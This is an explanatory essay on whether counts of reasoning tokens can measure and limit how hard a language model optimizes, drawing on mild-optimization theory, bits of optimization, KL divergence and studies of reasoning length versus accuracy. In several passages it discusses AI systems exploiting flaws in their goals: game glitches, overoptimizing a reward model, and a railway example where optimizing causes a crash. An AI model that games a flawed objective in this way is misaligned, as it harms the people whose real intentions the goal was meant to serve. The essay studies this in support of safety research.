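# Reasoning-token counts as a proxy for how much a model optimizes

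## Reasoning tokens, effort settings and the idea of limiting optimization

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text before it answers. In this text it may work through a calculation, try an approach and drop it, or check a result. Developers measure the text in tokens, the small units that a language model reads and writes, and the number of tokens can seem to show how much the model is optimizing. Some AI safety researchers want systems that pursue a goal well enough and then stop. A quantity that rises when a system optimizes more, and that people can turn down, would help with this.

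### Tokens, forward passes and the reasoning section

A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. To produce one, the model runs the prompt and everything it has written so far through all the layers of its network. This run, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software uses those probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the next pass on the longer text. *What Does a Token Cost?* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the tokens so far as the complete state of the process at each step.

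A standard model does the same amount of computation for each token, whether that token is a comma or part of the step that decides a proof. If it has to answer immediately, it must choose the first word of its answer in a single pass over the question. Writing out its reasoning first gives it one more pass per token, and each pass can use the tokens already written. Lee, Han and Kim (2026) note in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* that longer reasoning often improves results on mathematical, scientific and symbolic problems, but that on some problems the model keeps generating tokens after its answer has settled, and on others it uses the whole budget without making progress.

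The model generates the reasoning section with the same network and procedure as the visible answer that follows. A boundary in the output separates the two, and developers treat them differently. According to its developer guide, OpenAI withholds the reasoning text from customers but reports the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response and bills them as output. The number ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands. An example in Google's *Gemini thinking* has 297 reasoning tokens and 171 tokens of visible answer. Newer models also reason between calls to outside tools, so the reasoning isn't always a single block at the start.

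A model can use many reasoning tokens even on an easy question. In an example from Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a Gemini model solving x² + 4x + 4 = 0 used 1,525 tokens, 886 of them for reasoning. In a sample of a model's reasoning about this equation on the same page, the model finds x = −2 by factoring, then confirms it by using the quadratic formula, completing the square, and substituting the result back in.

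### What a token costs

A forward pass takes about 2 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) per active parameter for each token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this rule to budget training runs in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A derivation in *CWM* (2025) shows that the factor of two comes from one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Active parameters are the weights used to produce a token, which in a dense model is all of them. A mixture-of-experts model holds many subnetworks and uses only a few for each token, so its active parameters are a small part of the total.

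DeepSeek V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has about 37 billion active parameters out of some 700 billion, according to figures Reiner Pope gave on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Each token therefore takes about 2 × 37 billion = 74 billion operations, and 1,000 reasoning tokens take 74 trillion. A dense model with 4 billion parameters uses 8 billion operations per token, so it would have to write 9,250 tokens to match the computation DeepSeek V3 uses in 1,000.

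The rule leaves out attention, the part of the network in which each token draws on earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text grows. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the attention term equals the parameter term when the number of tokens in the text is about twelve times the model's width, which is the number of values the network carries for each token. The research group Epoch AI gives the width of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as 8,192, so the two terms are equal near 100,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, attention adds about a tenth to the parameter term. Within one model, the token count therefore tracks computation closely for reasoning of ordinary length but understates it for the longest reasoning.

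The number of operations alone doesn't determine how much money or time a model takes to run. Epoch AI points out that when a service generates text quickly, reading the weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, and a mixture-of-experts model then loses the advantage of its few active parameters.

Even when tokens take equal compute to generate, some are harder to predict than others, and a token count weights them all equally. Du and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model write correct answers to mathematics and coding problems, then checked whether smaller models could predict each token from the correct text before it. A model with half a billion parameters predicted 92 to 95 per cent of the tokens correctly. The few it missed matter a great deal, though. When the small model wrote 64 tokens on its own before the large one took over again, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage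 points.

### How developers control the length of reasoning

The usual control today is the effort setting. OpenAI's levels are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though not every model accepts every level. Within a level, the model still uses fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Anthropic offers five levels, from low to max. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so at a low level Claude models still reason about hard problems, but less than at a higher one. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, low lets the model skip the reasoning section on simple tasks, and max makes it reason every time with no constraint on depth. Lower effort also makes tool calls fewer and terser, but it barely changes the length of replies on Claude Fable 5.2.

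An effort level does not correspond to a fixed amount of reasoning. Anthropic warns that the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 are calibrated differently from those of Claude Sonnet 5, so the same setting produces a different amount of reasoning. OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode, independent of the effort setting, that puts more model work into an answer.

Token caps are set as numbers. OpenAI's cap covers the reasoning and the visible answer together. A response that reaches the cap stops, sometimes before any visible answer appears, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI advises leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. Google describes its cap as a hard cutoff that does not change how the model allocates its reasoning. Such caps are awkward for limiting optimization because they interrupt the model partway without giving it a reason to aim lower from the start.

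Some developers let users limit the reasoning section alone, but this option is being phased out. AWS's *Extended thinking* describes a parameter that sets the maximum number of tokens Claude may use for internal reasoning. Several newer Claude models reject that parameter and take an effort setting instead, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*. Google made a similar change with Gemini 3, replacing a token budget, which was only a soft limit, with named levels. Users now mostly choose a level of effort and see the token count afterwards.

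Developers can also act on length during training. In reinforcement learning a model produces answers, receives a score for each, called the reward, and its weights shift toward whatever scored well. A length penalty is a term in the reward that makes longer reasoning score worse. In the simplest form,

reward = task score − λ × number of reasoning tokens,

where λ sets the price of a token. The DatologyAI team (2026), in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, list this kind of reward shaping among several routes to shorter output, next to penalties that act while the model is generating and their own preferred method, training on concise and correct data. An effort setting or a cap leaves the weights as they are. A length penalty changes them, and with them the model's behaviour at every setting.

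### Mild optimization

The wish to make AI systems try less hard is older than reasoning models. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the term for pursuing a goal well enough without pushing for the highest possible score. A mild optimizer asked to paint one car pink paints the car and stops. It does not go on to fill the galaxies with pink cars or try to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score.

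A modest goal does not produce this behaviour by itself. If a system scores 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, then in an uncertain world it still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance, so it always has something to gain from further effort. Another rule, called satisficing, is to accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. This allows mild optimization but doesn't require it, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also passes, and so might a plan to build a second system that optimizes harder. Low impact is also different from mild optimization. A system told to disturb its surroundings as little as possible may optimize as hard as it can to bring the disturbance toward zero, and in doing so break a measure of disturbance that has even a small flaw.

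Flaws of that sort are the main reason to want mildness. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Jessica Taylor and three co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, observes that a system that learns to play a video game from its score will exploit glitches in the game if it can find them, and that a more capable system is better at finding them. Greater skill can therefore make a system less likely to do what its designers meant. In their example of a modest goal gone wrong, a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips uses every resource it has to make sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors were not faulty.

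Taylor and colleagues list mild optimization as one of eight open research areas. They want systems that "try as hard as necessary but no harder". They thought many AI systems of the time were mild only because they lacked the resources and abilities to optimize harder, and they expected that safeguard to weaken as systems improved.

Regularization, a standard tool in machine learning for limiting excess, often means adding a term to the training objective that penalizes an unwanted property. Taylor and colleagues considered it but did not see how to regularize against optimizing too hard, since nobody had a clear way to measure optimization. They knew of formal metrics for something like the ability to optimize, but not of any attempt to penalize too much of it. The examples they could cite of limiting optimization were makeshift. Engineers stop a training run early so that the model does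 not fit its training data too closely. Game designers restrict how deeply a computer opponent can search, because an unrestricted chess program would beat almost anyone who played it.

### Why a token count looks like the missing measure

A limit on reasoning tokens resembles a limit on search depth. The count is easy to obtain, since developers return it with each response even when they withhold the text. It also depends little on how a model splits text into tokens. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, ran the tokenizers of several mainstream models over the same set of outputs and found that the totals differed by at most 10 per cent. The DatologyAI team still caution against comparing raw counts between models, and the arithmetic above supports them, since the computation behind each token can differ ninefold. Methods for reducing the count already exist, both for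 individual requests and in training.

The argument for using token counts as a proxy is that, within one model, each token takes about the same computation, so more tokens mean more computation. A reasoning model is supposed to use the extra computation to propose, compare and check possible answers. More of that search should turn up answers that score higher on the goal, including answers that exploit a flaw in the goal. A limit on tokens should therefore limit how hard the model optimizes. The first step is sound for a single model and texts of moderate length. The later steps are claims about what models do with their tokens, and the sample with the quadratic equation gives some reason to doubt them, since the tokens after the factoring did not change the answer.

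Even if reasoning tokens measure effort when nothing else changes, a lower count could mean either that a model is optimizing less or that it is optimizing in ways the count does not capture. A larger model does more computation per token, and a stronger one may need fewer tokens for the same result. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 at its lower effort settings often outperforms earlier Claude models at xhigh. A user can also draw many short answers and keep the best, which improves the result while keeping each answer's count low. A model can reason in text outside the counted section, or express its reasoning in fewer, denser words. Google Cloud notes that two of its Gemini 2.5 models may still write reasoning-style text in their output when the reasoning budget is zero. A network can also carry out several steps in its hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers, without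 writing them down.

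## What it means to optimize more or less

When people say that a model optimizes more, they may mean that it does more computation, considers more options, departs further from its usual behaviour, or gets a better result. For a chess program choosing a move, the corresponding measures could be the number of arithmetic operations it performs, the number of positions it examines, how far its choice of moves has shifted from what it would play by default, and how few legal moves are at least as good as the one it plays.

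These quantities often rise together, but one can rise without the others. Inefficient code performs more operations without examining more positions. A program that searches the wrong lines of play can examine millions of positions and miss the best move. A program retrained to sacrifice pieces at every opportunity is far from its default and plays worse. A strong program may find the best move after examining very few positions.

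Within one model, the number of reasoning tokens tracks computation, but researchers who want mild optimization care mainly about the result. Anyone who argues for counting tokens therefore has to show how computation relates to the result.

### Bits of optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure of the result in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a set of possible outcomes and a preference ordering, which ranks them from worst to best. The optimization power of an outcome x is

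OP(x) = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as x),

and the unit is the bit. Suppose there are eight outcomes and a system achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, the share is 1/4, and the system has achieved 2 bits. The best outcome would give 3 bits. The worst gives 0, since every outcome is at least as good.

Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that do as well or better. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Alex Altair ranks the results of three coin flips by the number of heads. One of the eight possible sequences has three heads, so that result gives 3 bits. Two heads gives 1 bit, because four of the eight sequences have at least two heads. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because real optimization produces results far too rare to express comfortably as fractions. For example, a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters would not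 be nearly enough to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott and a co-author, 2023) refines the measure by replacing the simple share with a default distribution, the probabilities of the outcomes if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. Two bits then means that the default had a 1/4 chance of doing at least this well. For a language model, the default could be the base policy, the model's distribution over outputs before any extra selection or training. A correct answer then counts as 2 bits if the base policy solves the problem in a quarter of its attempts, and 10 bits if it solves the problem once in 1,024 attempts.

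They also extend the measure from outcomes to actions by averaging the bits over the outcomes an action might lead to. With eight equally likely outcomes, an action with an even chance of producing the best or the second worst gets about 1.6 bits on average, while an action certain to produce the third best gets about 1.4. Whether the gamble is the better choice depends on how much each outcome is worth, which a ranking doesn't show.

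A utility function captures how much better one outcome is than another, since it assigns each outcome a number. But the scale and zero point of those numbers are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a sound measure should not change if every utility is multiplied by ten or increased by five. MacDermott and a co-author tried measuring each utility from the worst outcome, then calculating the share of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as a given outcome. They rejected this version because it depends too much on the worst outcome, even when that outcome is impossible. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10, the middle one gets 0 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises it to 0.58 bits, almost the same as under the plain ranking. They also examined a proposal by John Wentworth that converts utilities into probabilities,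 and found that each extra "bit" was just an extra unit of utility, so rescaling the utilities rescaled the bits. They did not find a version that satisfied them.

### What the bits leave out

The number of bits depends heavily on the default. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and only one 100-token text counts as correct. That answer has about 1,660 bits compared with tokens drawn at random, but only 2 compared with a base policy that gets it right a quarter of the time. Altair accepts that there is not always an objective choice of default, and says that the more one assumes about a system, the less surprising its results become. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers this a serious flaw, because getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible default must already include how hard things are to get, which is close to what the measure was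 meant to quantify.

Bits also measure how rare an outcome is, not how much better it is. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong points out that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. One reply gives an example in which solutions have values between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. A single bit is enough to get one of those, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. A small gain in score can still be dangerous, though, if a rare and disastrous plan scores only slightly higher than an ordinary one on the goal as written.

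The bits also don't measure difficulty. Another commenter there compares subtraction, which is easy, with Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Nobody knows a fast method for every satisfiability problem. Yet one can choose examples of each that a random guess is equally likely to solve, and then a pocket calculator gets as many bits as a machine that could solve any satisfiability problem. Critics in the same discussion add that an exhaustive search would get the highest possible score. Armstrong replies that time limits count indirectly, since a search that runs out of time achieves nothing and gets zero.

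These last objections matter less for limiting results than for measuring intelligence. A later commenter on Yudkowsky's post distinguishes power, which an observer can see in the world without knowing how a mind works, from effort, which depends on the search method and how much work each step takes. Bits measure power, while token counts at best measure effort, and very different amounts of effort can produce the same power.

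### Distance from a base policy

Yudkowsky conceded that for most real problems nobody can calculate the bits exactly. Machine learning researchers more often measure how far a model has moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) defines it for two distributions p and q as

KL(p‖q) = average over z drawn from p of log(p(z)/q(z)).

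Here q is the base policy, p is the new policy and z is an output. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours outputs the base policy rarely produced. With base-2 logarithms the unit is again the bit, but many papers use natural logarithms, which give the divergence in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

KL divergence and Yudkowsky's measure agree in one simple case. Suppose the base policy answers correctly a quarter of the time, and the new policy gives the same correct answers in the same proportions but never a wrong one. Each correct answer is then four times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

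They usually differ, because a policy can move in ways that have nothing to do with the goal. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the total equals the divergence between the two distributions of answers plus the average divergence in how each answer is worded. A model that starts to phrase its reasoning in an unusual style can therefore move a long way while giving the same answers as before.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used KL divergence to measure how hard they had optimized language models against reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answer people would prefer. KL divergence gave clean trends within each method. But reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to reach the same improvement as best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. They concluded that KL divergence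 should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Another possible measure was the score being optimized, and the two methods looked more alike on it. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained with image-based rewards, likewise found that distance from the starting policy did not explain the differences in outcomes, since policies trained on two different rewards had ended up at nearly the same distance.

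Even so, theories of why optimization should be limited tend to describe it as a shift in probabilities. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) define an optimizer by how it changes a probability distribution over states of the world. At power k = 0, the distribution does not change. As k grows, the expected value of the agent's target never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on states where the target is close to its maximum. Their main example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the initial probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the agent's value for that state, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

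Their railway example shows how this can go wrong. An agent controls two switches as two trains approach a junction. People give the value 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to one of them turning, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. The agent has the same values except that it gives the crash 1.0. If all four states start out equally likely, the Boltzmann formula gives these results:

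| Power k | Chance of a crash | Expected value to the agent | Expected value to people | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.03 bits |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.95 bits |
| no limit | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 2 bits |

In this case any amount of optimization makes things worse for people. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that a limited amount can help. Its agent maximizes λ times its expected reward minus the KL divergence from a set of harmless policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment. The paper calls λ the optimization pressure, and the solution has the same form as the Boltzmann optimizer, with λ in place of k. Under certain conditions, maximizing a flawed reward without limit is catastrophic. Under a mild further condition, there is some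 flawed reward and some positive λ with which the agent outperforms the best harmless policy. The theorem does not give designers a way to find a good value of λ.

In both models, the quantity to limit is a change in what the system is likely to do. Neither k nor λ measures computation. An agent with a good memory could reach the last row of the railway table with no more computation than it needed to reach the first.

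### Search while answering and search stored in the weights

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of optimization. Direct optimization works out a solution when the problem arrives, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves and replies and picks the branch that ends best. Amortized optimization happens beforehand, when a network trains on many problems with good solutions and learns to go straight from a problem to a solution. Training takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes only a forward pass, so the training computation is spread over all the uses. Similarly, a chess master can often see the right move at once because most of the search behind it took place in earlier years of study and play.

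The strongest chess programs combine search with trained networks. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Leela Chess Zero guides its tree search with a network's predictions. Stockfish 16 searches using a network trained on an earlier Stockfish's evaluations, so the results of old searches have become part of the new program's weights. Ruoss and colleagues went further and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to imitate a strong chess engine. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that this transformer reached grandmaster-level strength without any search.

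Suppose a chess position has 32 legal moves and one of them is best. Playing the best move rather than a random legal one counts as 5 bits of optimization, whether a program examines a million positions to find it or a network produces it in one pass. Yudkowsky made a related point about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers only had to optimize once, when they built it, while the program had to optimize again in every game.

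Millidge regards nearly all of modern machine learning as amortized, but he suggests in a footnote that prompting a language model to reason step by step brings out a very basic form of direct optimization. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length, which has made the direct part much larger. A limit on reasoning tokens restricts that part but does not remove what training has already put into the weights. Further training may also let a model answer in a few tokens a question that used to take it thousands.

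Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to carry different risks. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways unlike anything it has done before. An amortized optimizer depends on how well its training generalizes, and he expects it to stay closer to its past behaviour. If he is right, limiting direct search would have some value even when a model keeps all its learned skill. He was unsure whether training could also produce a direct optimizer inside the network. He thought a single forward pass left little room for one, because search usually takes many repeated steps, but he allowed that one might form across several passes.

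### The argument for counting tokens

With these distinctions, the case for using the token count as a proxy comes down to four premises:

1. More reasoning tokens mean more computation.
2. That computation goes into searching for options or checking them.
3. More searching and checking carries the result further towards the objective.
4. All effort outside the count stays fixed.

If all four premises hold, a lower count means a result that ranks lower in the preference ordering. Each can fail separately, and different evidence bears on each.

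The link between tokens and computation is the easiest to test because engineers can count the operations behind each response. In a standard model, the link holds because each forward pass takes a fixed amount of computation, plus some extra for attention in long texts. A model whose shorter responses regularly took more operations than its longer ones would refute it. This could happen in a network that varies how many times it runs its layers before producing a token.

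To find out whether the computation goes into searching and checking, researchers have to interfere with the reasoning. They can stop it at different points and ask for an answer, replace part of it with meaningless filler, or change an intermediate result and see whether the answer changes too. If filler worked as well as the original text, the model could not be benefiting from the options written there. If a model's answer never changed after the first tenth of its reasoning, the rest might be checking or repetition. Counting the distinct approaches and real tests in the text would help show which.

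Whether more search improves the result is a separate question. In Google's quadratic-equation example, the later tokens were used for checking and did not advance the result. Testing the premise that more search helps requires giving the same model the same questions with more and less reasoning. Comparing across questions would mislead, because hard questions tend to produce both long reasoning and wrong answers. If scores stayed level or fell as experimenters lengthened the reasoning, the premise would be false for those tasks.

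The score in such an experiment must be the one the model is optimizing. When Gao and colleagues optimized harder against a reward model, the true quality of the answers eventually fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Such a result, called overoptimization, would support the premise, because the system did get further towards its objective. A token limit is meant to prevent this outcome.

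Tasks with only right and wrong answers limit how much optimization reasoning can add. If the base policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, no amount of reasoning can add more than 2 bits. Open-ended goals, such as making a program as fast as possible or earning as much money as possible, leave room for more optimization and are closer to what worries people who want mild optimization. We may therefore learn little about such goals from evidence on school mathematics.

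The premise that everything else stays fixed is more about the setting than the reasoning. It fails if effort shifts to something the token count does not include, such as a larger model or many samples, and the result improves while the count stays level or falls. To refute the premise in a given case, researchers would need to show that this extra effort made a difference, for example by removing it and seeing the result get worse.

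How much this premise matters depends on the purpose of the count. A researcher comparing two runs of one model can hold the number of samples and the tools constant and treat the token count as a rough sign of effort. A regulator or developer who limits tokens has less control, because users still want good results and now have a reason to find another kind of effort. If results improve as token use rises when nobody restricts it, that is weak evidence that a restriction will hold results down.

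## Longer and shorter reasoning within one model

A token count should work best as a proxy when one model with a standard architecture answers each question once. Each token then takes about the same computation, and differences in computation can't come from a larger network or extra samples. Researchers have studied this case closely, but they have mostly compared the length of the reasoning with how hard the question is, whether the answer is right, or how coherent the steps are. None of these is the same as optimization, so how closely length correlates with them doesn't show whether it rises with optimization.

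### Accuracy and the reasoning budget

The best evidence for the proxy comes from raising a model's effort setting and measuring the change in accuracy. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the low, medium and high effort levels of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Only the instructions to the model differ between levels. Higher levels produced longer reasoning and more correct answers on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

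How much long reasoning helps depends on the difficulty of the problem. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) compared versions of the same model with and without long reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles that can be enlarged by adding disks or blocks. On small puzzles, the version without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning version did better. On the largest puzzles, both scored zero, although the reasoning version got further before it failed.

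Extending the reasoning on a single question can also stop helping. The s1 method, from early 2025, appends the word "wait" to keep the model reasoning, and its developers reported better results. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies in which appending it repeatedly helped at first and then lowered accuracy.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found a similar peak without adding anything to the text. They sampled responses to mathematics questions from three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and compared the length of each response with the average length of correct responses to the same question. On questions that a model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy was highest near that average or slightly below it, and fell as responses got longer or shorter. On easier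 and harder questions, length made little difference. Part of the peak may come from the method. The correct responses set both the zero point and the scale for measuring length, so when a question has only a few of them, they are pulled towards the middle and the wrong responses are left more spread out.

Length matters little on the easy questions because the model already answers them correctly more than three quarters of the time. A guaranteed correct answer is therefore worth at most 0.42 bits compared with the model's ordinary behaviour, so longer reasoning has almost nothing to add. The hard questions are more informative because a correct answer there was worth at least 2 bits. Longer responses to these questions were hardly more likely to be correct.

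### Token counts and difficulty

In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning predicted how long people take on the same problems. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a type of task and was 0.97 between types. In one of several critical replies, Vankov and colleagues found that changing the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also pointed to lengthy reasoning about 2 + 2 and suggested that the model had simply learned to be verbose.

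Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, addressed the dispute by running GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at all three effort levels on six tasks, ranging from arithmetic and syllogisms to judgments about everyday causes. They then compared token counts with human response times. Within each task, the correlation was positive for both models at every level, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91. Between tasks, it was about 0.89 at every level.

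Hu and Wang compared arithmetic problems with and without carrying, with two and three numbers, with one and two digits, and with addition and subtraction. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the version that people find harder took more tokens. Carrying reliably slows people down when the problem is in numerals but not when it is in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed much the same pattern, which verbosity alone would not explain.

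Hu and Wang also found that changing the effort setting left the match unchanged, but this is weaker than it sounds because the setting barely changed the token counts. In arithmetic, the average count was almost the same at low and high effort, so the match had little opportunity to change. Their statistical tests of whether it changed were also inconclusive. Hu and Wang suggest that the setting works as a ceiling, while training determines how many tokens each problem gets. This fits with the larger effect that Chen and colleagues saw on competition mathematics, where a model is more likely to reach a ceiling. Anyone who uses a low setting to limit optimization should therefore check that the token count has fallen.

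Human response times are only an indirect guide to how much work a problem needs. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) counted the steps exactly by solving mazes with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. A* repeatedly picks the candidate cell with the lowest sum of distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal, then adds that cell's neighbours to the candidates. They logged every cell A* added or finished with, so the length of the log was proportional to the number of operations.

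They then trained a network with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 of these mazes, each 30 by 30 cells, to write the log and then the path. It found a correct path in 80 per cent of new mazes from the same generator, and the length of its log roughly followed the true length. The relation disappeared on mazes from some other generators. The network solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, and on some of the others it wrote up to the limit of 32,000 tokens without finding a path.

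Writing 32,000 tokens takes this network about 24 trillion operations, not counting attention. The token count therefore tracked how much computation the network did, but not how much the problem required. Palod and colleagues conclude that length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data. This network was trained only on mazes, so an empty grid was unfamiliar to it, though easy for a person.

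The result may not carry over to commercial reasoning models. The maze network learned by copying logs and never received a reward for a correct answer. Hu and Wang report earlier work in which models trained to imitate another model's reasoning matched human difficulty less closely than the original did, with the average correlation falling from 0.64 to 0.34. Imitation may therefore explain some of the failure. But small sums and syllogisms are common in training data, so familiarity may have helped the GPT-OSS models match people. A fair test would give models trained by reinforcement learning an unfamiliar kind of problem with a known number of steps.

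### Longer responses are more often wrong

Chen and colleagues found that a model's longer responses tended to be correct less often than its shorter ones, the opposite of what one might expect if longer reasoning carried a model further towards its goal. They tested eight model variants, including both GPT-OSS models at each effort level, on GPQA-Diamond and three sets of competition mathematics problems. For each variant and benchmark, they sampled 25 responses per question, sorted the responses by length into five equal groups, and correlated length with accuracy across the groups. The average correlation was −0.594.

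Correlations were negative in 29 of the 32 combinations. The three exceptions all came from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, including a correlation of 0.871 on one mathematics set. At high effort, the same model's correlations ranged from −0.755 to −0.970. A peak at a moderate length would produce this pattern, because most responses would fall short of the peak at low effort and many would exceed it at high effort. The smaller GPT-OSS model doesn't fit this explanation, because its correlations were negative at every effort level.

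These figures look stronger than they are. Averaging within five groups removes most of the variation between individual responses, so a correlation of −0.97 doesn't mean that length almost determines whether a given answer is right. Pooling the questions is a bigger problem. Suppose a model averages about 4,000 tokens and 95 per cent accuracy on an easy question, but 16,000 tokens and 30 per cent accuracy on a hard one. The longest responses will nearly all be attempts at the hard question, so the correlation will be negative even if extra reasoning helps on both. Chen and colleagues describe no correction for this.

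Models write more on harder questions. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) divided mathematics problems into thirds by how often a model solved them, and found that models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third as on the easiest. On logic puzzles built by Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), GPT-5's average rose from 4,154 tokens on the easiest level to 19,862 on the hardest, while its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 5.7 per cent.

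Comparing responses to the same question removes this effect. Feng and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question from ten models, and subtracted each question's averages before correlating length with correctness. Shorter responses were still more accurate for most models, and in mathematics this pattern was clearest on the harder problems. Hassid and colleagues sampled 20 responses per question and compared the shortest with the longest. The gap in accuracy was largest for Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B on three mathematics competitions, where its shortest responses were correct 63.4 per cent of the time, randomly chosen ones 47.7 per cent and the longest 28.9 per cent.

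The relation is weaker in science. On GPQA-Diamond, an updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.8 per cent with its shortest responses and 76.2 per cent with randomly chosen ones. On the hardest third of those questions, all four models' correct responses were as long as their wrong ones or slightly longer. Difficulty therefore explains part of Chen and colleagues' −0.594, but in mathematics some negative relation remains after controlling for difficulty. Because the studies measure the relation in different ways, they don't show how much of it difficulty explains.

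Even on the same question, mistakes may cause longer reasoning rather than result from it, because a model that starts with a wrong approach has more left to write. To investigate this, Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each piece of reasoning as a graph of steps and mark the abandoned attempts. The share of steps in abandoned attempts predicted errors more consistently than length did.

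They then took reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer, cut it off after an abandoned attempt, and let the model continue with or without that attempt in the text. DeepSeek-R1 went on to the right answer 9.7 per cent of the time with the last abandoned attempt left in, and 23.8 per cent with it removed. For GPT-OSS-120B, removing it raised success from 16.5 to 27.3 per cent. Trying and dropping approaches is search, so these tokens fit the assumption behind counting them, but leaving the failed attempts in the text made success less likely.

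### Deep-thinking tokens

Chen and colleagues wanted a measure of effort that distinguishes productive tokens from filler, so they looked at how the network computes each token. Normally, the model converts only the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. The researchers applied the same conversion to every layer's output, which gives a provisional prediction at each depth.

The researchers then compared each provisional prediction with the final one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they don't overlap. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. A token that settles at least 85 per cent of the way through the layers is a deep-thinking token. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, so its deep-thinking tokens are those that settle at layer 31 or later. In one example, words such as "and" and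 "is" settled early, while results after an equals sign and the final answer settled late.

The deep-thinking ratio is the share of a response's tokens that pass this test. Its correlation with accuracy averaged 0.687, and the correlation was negative in only 2 of the 32 combinations. This is a large improvement over length but a smaller improvement over simpler measures of the model's confidence, such as self-certainty, which uses only the final probabilities and reached 0.605. Both figures come from the same pooled comparison as the figure for length, so differences between questions may have affected all three.

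The result also depends on the divergence measure. Replacing Jensen–Shannon divergence with KL divergence changed the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025 from 0.869 to −0.698. A separate study, *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026), found that the test picks out too many tokens to be informative alone, and combined it with a second test for tokens relevant to the answer.

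A token that settles early still passes through every layer, so a high ratio doesn't mean more computation per token. The ratio also fell at higher effort levels for GPT-OSS-120B, even though the model gave more correct answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning spreads the work over more tokens, each of which needs less revision. They warn against comparing ratios between models or effort levels.

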